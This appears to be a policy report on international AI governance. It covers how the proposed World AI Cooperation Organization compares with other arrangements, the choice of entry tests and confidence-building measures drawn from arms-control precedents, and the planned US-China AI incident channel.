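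Kazakhstan has been the most openly enthusiastic member government. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI and digital development to sign, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, so both may see WAICO mainly as a source of investment and technology. Brazil still adheres to the OECD principles and belongs to the Global Partnership on AI after signing, so another membership may be insurance for a middle power like Brazil. These motives are inferred from what the three governments did, and Indonesia and Brazil may have had other reasons.

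Critics ask who will pay for WAICO, who will decide, and how a body open to all can make effective rules. Guey and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to WAICO, repeat these questions and treat its lack of institutional machinery as the main thing to watch. The worry is greater because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and ratified first, and its core AI industries were worth about $175 billion in 2025, by Xinhua's figures. If votes or budgets follow contributions, members will join on equal terms but have unequal influence. Harmonised technical standards could also favour products from China, the only member with companies near the frontier of AI. Open-source software reduces that risk, since a government can run and adapt a downloaded model without its maker's help, but it would still need suppliers for chips and cloud services.

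The remaining objection is that the United States is not a member of WAICO. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that American officials had just told a UN meeting that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. An Asian diplomat quoted in the article was less enthusiastic about China's role than Tokayev, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

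WAICO has already given its members a standing place in AI diplomacy, which supporters are right to value. Whether it can do useful work depends on terms that are still missing, including the voting rule and the budget. A small state should want to see both before it ratifies, even if it was happy to sign.

### How WAICO scores against 14 other arrangements

Guey and colleagues tried to locate WAICO among existing AI institutions in June 2026, a month before the signing. They scored its proposed design and 14 other texts and bodies from public documents. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. Emphasis on development runs from 0 to 2. A further score from 0 to 5 measures machinery: a body earns a point if it has published its charter, and another for each of a secretariat, a budget, a voting procedure and a clear list of members. They also combined five themes into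 an index of political orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each theme scores 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how strongly the founding text emphasises it. The table shows about half of the cases.

| Arrangement | Entry test | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
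| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |

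Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap, because no existing organisation combines membership for any state, the absence of a values test and an agenda centred on development. They also find that bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, while bodies open to all are more willing to stress sovereignty and development. The average scores support this finding, at −1.25 for the four arrangements with a values test and about +1.1 for the four open to any state.

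But the gap is narrower than it sounds. The index adds three themes and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1. It is open to all states and puts as much emphasis on development as WAICO does. Its score is half a point from that of China's initiative, a difference one coder could close by marking a single theme 0.5 instead of 1.

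The link between the entry rule and the agenda is also weaker than it appears from the averages. Two of the four open arrangements are Chinese proposals, one of which grew out of the other, and the remaining two average only +0.5. Bletchley Park had no values test and included China, yet it scores −1, while BRICS is a club and scores +2. Who founded a body predicts its orientation about as well as its entry rule does, probably because founders choose both. Removing the values test from a Western-led text would not by itself make it a text about development.

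Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They published their dataset so that others can check it, and they acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether independent coders would give the same scores. They considered whether the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that works on the digital divide and admits every state, already fills the gap. They excluded it as a technical body, which is defensible but means that the gap depends partly on how it is defined. The finding least sensitive to coding is that the Western-led arrangements have put little emphasis on development.

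Guey and colleagues expected WAICO's members to be mainly developing countries, to face no political condition, and to overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI. These forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. The known signatories fit the first, and nothing in the official announcements contradicts the second. The overlap with the Global Partnership includes Brazil and Serbia. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Some governments see no difficulty in joining both sides of a field that Guey and colleagues describe as having two poles.

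### Capability and conduct

Guey and colleagues code only the OECD principles as testing capability, and the label doesn't fit well, since adherents include Peru and Egypt. No major AI body yet admits states because they host frontier AI or meet a safety standard. Older agreements show the effects of such tests.

Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty, but a state that joined after the founders gets a vote only while it does substantial scientific research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. India and Brazil qualified in 1983 and China in 1985. The rule encouraged governments to do more polar science, which the founders wanted. An AI agreement that gave votes only to hosts of frontier developers would likewise encourage governments to acquire one, which would work against an agreement meant to slow frontier training.

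A capability test would now admit the United States and China and perhaps a few others. Its great advantage is that these states can negotiate about the systems they control, without lengthy debate over principles. But other states would conclude that influence comes from building powerful AI. The threshold would also keep moving, and members would have to decide whether a state stays in when its leading company falls behind or moves abroad.

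Under a conduct test, a state qualifies by what its government does. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology, uses both kinds of test. An applicant must make or export relevant goods, and it must also run effective export controls. India joined in 2017 after changing its control lists, which suggests that a conduct test can alter a state's behaviour before it joins. But China remains outside, and because existing members admit newcomers by consensus, they can still make a political decision despite the written criteria.

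Conduct tests allow the most demanding content, because every member has already met the standard. But poor states may fail for lack of staff, even when they are willing to comply. Founders can reduce that problem by helping applicants qualify and letting them attend meetings in the meantime. Founders should also take the test themselves, or it will look like a disguised values test.

### One safety rule and ten states

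Suppose an agreement has only one rule. Before a company releases a frontier model, its home government must have an independent body test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and must send all members a summary of the results. The table shows who could join under each entry test, using the Council of Europe's procedure for the values test.

| State | Shared values | Sovereignty alone | Hosts a frontier developer | Has a capable testing body |
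|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Georgia | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not yet |
| Peru | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not yet |
| China | By invitation | Yes | Yes | If members accept it |
| India | By invitation | Yes | No | If members accept it |
| Brazil | By invitation | Yes | No | Probably not yet |
| Indonesia | By invitation | Yes | No | Probably not yet |
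| Kazakhstan | By invitation | Yes | No | Probably not yet |
| Kenya | By invitation | Yes | No | Probably not yet |

The last column involves some judgement, because other members might question the independence or skill of the national AI safety bodies that China and India each set up in 2025. Britain's entry in the column on developers is also debatable, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.

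Four states could join under the values test, and they could probably agree on publishing results and giving citizens a right to challenge a failure to test. But nobody would have to test Chinese models, and people in all four countries could download them. This membership would be close to useless against a danger that one careless release can create.

If sovereignty were the only requirement, all ten countries could join, and at least five of them (China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Georgia) have already signed WAICO's agreement. The testing duty would apply to only two or three of the ten. Those few could refuse to join unless the others changed "must" to "should" in that duty, and the others might well give in because they want the summaries. Some eligible countries may also not want to join. The United States, for example, has given no sign that it does.

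If the agreement admitted only states that host frontier developers, the United States and China could agree on exactly which questions testers should ask, and the agreement would cover most of the important models. But Kenya's health ministry would receive no summary of the tests on a model that its hospitals use. A rule that admitted states based on their conduct would eventually let Kenya join, and its officials could then check the summaries themselves, but they might need years to build a testing body, which would be too long.

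Drafters can set different conditions for different rights and duties. They could let any state join and receive the summaries, but require testing only from states with frontier developers. The detailed results might help an attacker, so drafters could restrict them to states that have shown they can keep them secret. Brazil and Kazakhstan could then be members from the first day without building a laboratory, and no one would have to judge their politics.

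Even if any state may join, the essential states may still decline. The agreement could be written to take effect only once the United States and China have both ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is open to any state but cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force because several of the 44 have not ratified. Two ratifications would be easier to get than 44, but requiring them would let either the United States or China block the agreement. Drafters should therefore put the parts that work without those two states, such as the exchange of incident reports, in a separate agreement that can start at once.

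## Choosing the first confidence-building measures

Rival governments that can't yet agree to limit what they build may still agree to tell one another more about what they are doing. In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise called Brasstacks in the desert near Pakistan. Pakistani commanders could see the troops gathering but couldn't tell whether they were rehearsing a war or about to start one, so they moved their own forces towards the border. India treated this as a threat and sent more troops. Neither government seems to have wanted a war, but each prepared for one because a wrong guess could have been disastrous.

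AI creates new versions of this problem. If software from abroad starts breaking into a port's computers, the government there may not know whether a company has lost control of an AI agent, a security test has reached the wrong network, or a foreign army has attacked. It also may not know whether a person or a machine decided to break in. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew relied on the first reading.

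### How routine information narrows the possibilities

Suppose that one in every 100 large troop movements near a border is preparation for an attack and the other 99 are exercises. A neighbour that sees such a movement, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of an attack at 1%. Now suppose both armies start giving notice of exercises. They announce 95% of the real ones, while an attacker disguises its preparations as an announced exercise 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives two very different answers:

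P(attack | notice) = (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

P(attack | no notice) = (0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 12%

The neighbour can worry less about announced exercises and focus on unannounced ones, which are now about 40 times as likely to be attacks. This works only if honest states routinely give notice. If they announced half of their exercises, the chance that an unannounced movement was an attack would be only 1.4%, and the neighbour would learn very little from the lack of notice.

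The UN's disarmament office describes confidence-building measures as planned procedures for preventing hostilities, avoiding escalation, reducing military tension and building mutual trust. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adds that they need not limit a state's development of AI. An arms limit caps what a state may own, whereas a confidence-building measure such as a notification rule lets an army keep all its tanks but requires it to tell its neighbours before moving many of them.

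A confidence-building measure is a routine that other states come to expect, so they learn something when a government suddenly stops following it. A goodwill gesture, such as a friendly visit or the release of a prisoner, happens once and creates no such expectation. States can attach verification to a confidence-building measure, as they can to an arms limit.

### How the European rules hardened

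European states developed the best-known set of these measures through the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The 35 states that signed the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) included the United States, Canada and almost every state in Europe, from the Soviet Union to San Marino. Smaller European countries had pressed for the Act's military measures, which were voluntary and modest. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) and *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) made the rules stricter.

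| Agreement | Size of exercise that requires notice | Notice period | Foreign observers | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Optional | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Compulsory invitation at 17,000 troops | Inspections on demand |
| Vienna, 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Compulsory invitation at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Inspections, and visits to check yearly data |

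The Helsinki rules had large gaps. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 km of its border with another European participant, so the Soviet Union did not have to announce exercises in most of its territory. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who has written about these measures for the OSCE, counts 72 large manoeuvres that states announced between 1975 and 1986. Foreign observers attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions. States also voluntarily announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19 of them.

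At Stockholm, states agreed to inspections that they could not refuse. A government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other had to agree within 24 hours, admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request and let them inspect for up to 48 hours. The inspected state could not delay an inspection by disputing the reasons for it, but it could close off sensitive sites and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that negotiators spent many hours on the procedures, so that an American team flying over the Soviet Union would go exactly where it wanted.

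The Stockholm rules also limited what states could do. No state could hold an exercise with more than 75,000 troops unless it had announced the exercise more than a year ahead. Exercises with more than 40,000 troops had to appear in a calendar that states exchanged every November. The rules did not reduce the size of armies, but they made it harder to gather troops for a surprise attack under cover of an exercise.

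The Vienna Document added a yearly exchange of data on each army's units, headquarters, personnel, major weapons and budget. A state worried by another's unusual military activity could ask for an explanation and expect an answer within 48 hours. Each state also named a contact point for dangerous military incidents. Later versions kept the threshold of 9,000 troops, and the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes an 11-year deadlock before governments agreed on that year's update.

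These measures could not stop a government that had decided on war. On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus how many troops and weapons were taking part in an exercise with Russia. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*, the Russian ambassador replied on television that the forces were below the notification limit and there was nothing to worry about. Two weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. The lack of a satisfactory answer had at least given the Baltic governments a warning. *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia's chief delegate to the Vienna talks doubts that the OSCE should take part in any future arms control mechanism.

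### India and Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil

Countries can agree on confidence-building measures without the large conference and decades of diplomacy behind the European ones. In December 1988 India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January since 1992 their diplomats have exchanged lists of those sites with their coordinates. The exchanges continued through a war in 1999 and a long military standoff in 2001–02. The most recent, in January 2026, came less than eight months after the two countries had spent four days attacking each other with aircraft, missiles and drones.

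The agreement is legally binding, which is unusual for a confidence-building measure, but it provides for no inspections, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. It has probably lasted because it costs almost nothing and needs no outside organisation. Each government also gains from listing its own sites, even if the other side's list is incomplete, because the ban then clearly covers the sites it has listed. But the exchange has a narrow purpose. It didn't prevent any of those crises, and it gives neither side information about what happens inside the buildings.

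In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both enriching uranium outside international safeguards, and each suspected that the other might want a bomb. Their presidents began inviting each other to formerly secret plants in 1987. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which still keeps a common record of the two countries' nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Later in 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signed an agreement that brought in IAEA inspectors as well.

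At the time, neither Argentina nor Brazil belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both had criticised as unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They had accepted close inspection by a neighbour, on equal terms, before they accepted a treaty they regarded as other people's rules. Similarly, two governments that would refuse testers from a Western-led body might let each other's experts examine the AI systems that run their power grids. But Argentina and Brazil had settled a long dispute over dams in 1979, and both had returned to civilian rule by 1985, so they started from a much better position than India and Pakistan.

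### UNIDIR's types of measure

Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of UNIDIR's project (the framing paper has the same main title), sorts existing measures into actions for states to take and actions to avoid. It divides the actions to take into transparency and cooperation.

| Type | What states do | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Exchange information on policies or activities, give warnings, host visits | Notice of planned spacecraft launches |
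| Cooperation | Name contact points, hold consultations, train one another's staff | Practice exercises for a global list of cyber contacts |
| Constraint | Agree to avoid or restrict certain conduct | The Vienna Document's limits on the number of large exercises |

Puscas finds constraint measures mostly in bilateral and regional agreements, and less often in agreements among many states. A group that includes both frontier developers and states with no AI industry will therefore find it easier to begin with transparency and cooperation measures. Almost any state can name a contact point, but a rule restraining frontier training would greatly restrict two members and leave most unaffected.

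The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a transparency measure can be easy to describe and still disappoint. Its members are supposed to file yearly forms on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, but Puscas reports that few do so consistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the larger and more persistent problem. Other governments file wrong information because their agencies don't coordinate or run out of time, and the resulting contradictions can create the suspicion that the forms are meant to remove. The questions on the forms have also fallen behind the science, which would be a greater danger with AI.

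### What states told UNIDIR

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR invited delegates from selected UN member states, from all the UN's regional groups, to a closed workshop. The delegates scored 16 ways of carrying out ten possible AI measures for political acceptability and likely impact, each on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Puscas doesn't name the states or give the number of respondents. The table shows eight of the 16.

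| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Bring experts together on misuse and the spread of weapons | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Support unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
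| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Only the military talks and the expert meetings on misuse scored at least 3.4 for both impact and acceptability. Principles for high-risk uses scored highest for impact but lower for acceptability, perhaps because, as Puscas suggests, they would commit governments to something. The military talks would only require officers to meet. National strategies were the most acceptable option and are among the least demanding, since a government can write one without consulting anyone abroad.

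These scores are weak evidence for ranking proposals that scored close together. If ten delegates answered, one person changing one score by one point would move an average by 0.1, which is the whole difference between several of the proposals. Delegates who attend a workshop on confidence-building measures are also likely to favour them. The low acceptability of new bodies is more informative, because the two proposals to create one were the only ones that scored below 3 for acceptability. Puscas suggests that some states may have been wary of duplicating existing talks, and that small delegations may lack the people for another series of meetings. A designer should therefore try to attach the first measures to a body that already meets.

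In the discussion, several participants also wanted training and help for states that don't develop AI, and some thought that small groups would settle on local standards that nobody could later turn into common ones. In separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mainly developing states) have insisted that voluntary measures must not replace binding law. The agreement could reassure them with a sentence stating that the measures do not settle whether a treaty is needed.

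### The 2023 workshop list and what became of it

Shoker and colleagues' proceedings come from a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Almost all the listed authors worked for American organisations. The participants proposed six groups of measures that companies or governments could carry out. The list is now partly dated, because GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time of the workshop.

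Crisis hotlines, the first item, would let rival governments ask each other who or what had caused an alarming event. The participants knew that a hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. An AI hotline shared by many states is still a proposal.

Incident sharing was less developed because the participants could not agree on which failures would count as incidents or why a company would report its own. EU law now requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but rival powers do not yet share a reporting system.

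System cards have spread the most. In them, a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish them with most of their major models. Shoker and colleagues noted that outsiders would have trouble checking the cards, partly because a card may describe the base model while the public uses a version with further training. They also noted that rival states could have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Published cards cover civilian products, so they contain little information about the systems that worry foreign armies most.

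Content provenance means recording where a picture, recording or text came from. A developer can attach a cryptographically signed history to a file or hide a watermark in it. Some developers now do both, and since September 2025 China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. The technical weaknesses that the workshop identified remain. Rewording can remove a watermark from text, and compressing an image can destroy some watermarks. The participants also suggested that a state could commit on its own to using these tools in its diplomacy. This idea deserves more attention because a forged video of a president matters most during a crisis.

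Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise, was the model for collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in Locked Shields in 2022. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which include Kenya and Singapore, have since begun regularly testing AI models together. China is not a member, so this practice has grown mainly among states that already trusted one another.

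The last item was sharing datasets and evaluations, such as collections of dangerous questions that a model should refuse to answer. Small laboratories could use them without hiring their own specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute now gives away its testing software, and researchers publish many safety tests. Questions about weapons are harder to share, because they can help an attacker and because export laws restrict some of the information. Shoker and colleagues recommended starting with material that is public but hard to find.

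Companies and friendly governments have thus adopted the measures on the list that also protect customers or improve products. The measures that depend on rivals responding to one another have advanced least. Shoker and colleagues doubted that access to shared data would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of data, and found no clear incentive that would.

### A procedure for choosing

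Drafters should first write down the misreading that each proposed measure would prevent, and drop any measure that would prevent none. They can then score the rest from 0 to 3 on four questions, with 3 always the best result:

- Secrets: how little would the measure reveal that a rival could use?
- Cost: could a poor state carry it out with the staff it has?
- Cheating: would it still help an honest state if others lied or did nothing?
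- Speed: could it start within three months (3), a year (2), two years (1) or only later (0)?

The scores below are rough judgements for a mixed group of about 40 states, including the United States and China.

| Measure | Secrets | Cost | Cheating | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange names of officials to call in an AI emergency | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Digitally sign official videos and statements | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
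| Test an open-weight model together and publish the results | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Publish who must approve high-risk government AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Give notice of very large training runs | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The contact list scores well because a government reveals only a few names and can check another state's number by calling it. A government that digitally signs its videos protects its own announcements even if no other state does the same. Joint testing is hard to cheat on because any member can download the model and repeat the test, although the testers reveal something about their methods. It scores only 1 on cost, but if richer members paid for staff and computing, that score could rise to 3 and the total to 10.

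Notice of training runs would place no burden on poor states, since they have no such runs to report. But a false or missing notice could reassure an honest state that ought to be worried. The United States and China may still value this measure from each other more than any other, so drafters shouldn't abandon it. They could postpone it until members can check the notices against chips or electricity use. A measure's total score shows how ready it is, not how important it is, so drafters should treat any score of 0 as a fault to repair before adoption, however high the total.

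Other groups will want to weight the criteria differently. If a group doubled the score for cheating because its members had a history of deception, the contact list and the signed videos would tie on 13, followed by joint testing on 11, the approval rules on 8 and the training notices on 5. Neighbours that already share a power grid might score the secrecy of a joint test differently from the United States and China.

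Once a measure has passed, the drafters need to word it so clearly that nobody can avoid complying by reinterpreting it. In a 2013 proposal that Puscas reproduces, UN experts on outer space recommended settling who does what, why, when and how for each measure, and then settling the same points for showing that it has been done. For the contact list, that might mean that each foreign ministry names two officials by 1 March, any member may place an unannounced test call, and all members see the results. The text should also set a date, perhaps a year later, for reviewing the measure. The Helsinki states expected experience to lead to more detailed rules, but they took 11 years to agree on them, and questions about AI models would be out of date long before that.

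### Software, deception and trust

Copying the Stockholm thresholds into an AI agreement would probably fail. The Stockholm rules depended on troops and vehicles that an inspector could count, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. Critics of confidence-building measures for AI also point out that satellites cannot photograph a model. Shoker and colleagues note that governments have therefore concentrated on controlling hardware, but that better algorithms, further training and open-source models weaken even that approach.

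Cybersecurity is a closer precedent. States can't see one another's hacking tools, but OSCE members agreed on cyber measures in 2013 and 2016, including contact points, consultations and lists of what each government means by technical terms. These measures rely on self-reporting and have given officials a way to ask questions, although state hacking has continued. For AI, the lesson is to begin with information that other states can test by using it, such as a telephone number they can call or an experiment they can repeat. Such measures won't reveal secret military systems, and governments shouldn't tell their publics that they will.

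Deception is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, a notice was reassuring because only 30% of attackers sent a false one. If every attacker sent one, the chance of an attack after a notice would return to about 1%, and the neighbour would have learned nothing. If it still believed the old figure of 0.3%, it would be worse off than with no notice. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention while running a large secret weapons programme. An AI developer's government could likewise publish an accurate card for a civilian model and say nothing about a more dangerous military version.

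This is a good reason to give heavy weight to the question about cheating and to avoid early measures that could persuade a state to relax its precautions, but it is a weaker reason to avoid disclosure altogether. Other governments can check a declaration against their own intelligence, and if they catch a state lying, they will trust its later assurances less.

Richter's history also suggests that confidence-building measures may follow trust rather than create it. He argues that governments could strengthen and fully apply the early European measures only once they had broadly accepted détente, the easing of Cold War tension. The Helsinki rules hardly advanced while relations were bad, and the Stockholm talks succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. Argentina and Brazil also improved their relations before they opened their nuclear plants to each other. On this evidence,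 a list of contacts is unlikely to reconcile the United States and China.

But India and Pakistan have exchanged their lists for over three decades with very little trust, so a sufficiently modest measure doesn't need much trust to work. The Helsinki rules were weak, but they gave negotiators a threshold to lower and a notice period to lengthen when Soviet policy changed. Richter says the first observations under the Stockholm rules, in 1987, confirmed compliance and helped officers on both sides develop trust. Politics probably decided when the European rules could be tightened, while the existing rules made tightening them easier. A first AI measure should therefore be undemanding enough for hostile governments to keep up when relations are bad, with a review date that lets them strengthen it when relations improve.

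## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents. They have published almost none of the channel's rules.

### What the United States and China agreed

During trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI talks as part of consultations on trade. The Americans wanted alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the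 proposal left out export controls on chips.

After the summit, each government published its own version of the result. The American wording comes from *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily, 2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
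|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

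"Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's name for AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept "AI". An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary medical program could later argue that it was not an "SI incident". One sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would remove that excuse.

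The boundary with military matters is also unclear. China's foreign ministry announced that the Chinese and US armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes its statement as light on details. If an AI agent broke into a naval computer, officials might not know whether to use the AI incident line or the military one.

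Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected both sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted either government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. China's summary did not include these aims.

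His description fits a government reporting on its own country's models, but it doesn't clearly cover a government that finds an intruder in its networks and wants to ask whether the other country's model is responsible. In a crisis, that question could be as useful as an alert, since the victim may notice the problem first.

### What November produced

On 17 November, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

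Chinese negotiators seem to have known about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted people on the Chinese side as saying that time was short in September and the details would wait for November. Its list of open questions, in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, covers which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

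Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safeguards but does not describe them. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions the incident channel. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month.

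By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or opened the line, so the leaders' own conversation may have been the only exchange. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle the details. But Bessent also said that the relationship between the two presidents now defines relations between their countries (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). A channel has to work after either man leaves office, so it needs written rules and permanent staff.

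### Three earlier channels

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the planned line to the Cold War "red telephone". The real Washington–Moscow line, which was not a telephone, is one of three precedents for different parts of the design problem.

| Channel | Members | When members use it | How they test it |
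|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow line, 1963 | 2 states | When either leader chooses | Test messages every hour |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | About 130, including a few international organisations | When radioactive material could reach another state in significant amounts | International exercises |
| UN directory of cyber contact points, 2024 | More than 110 states by 2025 | When a state wants to ask or warn another about a cyber incident | Regular test messages and a simulation |

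During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June and opened it in August. It used teleprinters because written text gave each side time to translate and think, and reduced the risk of mishearing. Each side wrote in its own language.

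American and Soviet leaders first made serious use of the line during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, exchanging about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying there to investigate. Soviet officers could check that message against the aircraft they saw. Leaders used the line in several later crises, including the 1973 war in the Middle East. No third state ever joined, and France and Britain set up their own lines to Moscow.

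The nuclear convention was a response to the Soviet government's delay in reporting the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The government gave other countries no warning for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radioactivity. Governments adopted the convention on 26 September, and it took effect in October. It requires a state to notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, any country that an accident may affect. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident at once and add details as it learns them.

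Japan reported to the IAEA after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the agency passed the information to other governments, though critics thought the agency was too slow and relied too much on what Japan supplied. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. When the IAEA asked, no state accepted responsibility, and Russia denied being the source although the measurements pointed to the southern Urals. The convention required states to report accidents and gave them a form for doing so, but neighbouring states still needed their own instruments to detect accidents that went unreported.

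The UN cyber directory has grown fastest because states that join it take on the fewest obligations. A state can name a diplomat and a technical expert, and the UN's disarmament office keeps the list. Joining is voluntary, and governments don't have to answer any particular question. The office sends test messages to check that contacts respond, and it held a simulation in 2025. States keep their real exchanges private, so outsiders can't judge how well the directory works in a serious incident.

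An AI channel could use written messages and constant testing, as the hotline does, require members to warn affected states, as the convention does, and be as easy to join as the directory.

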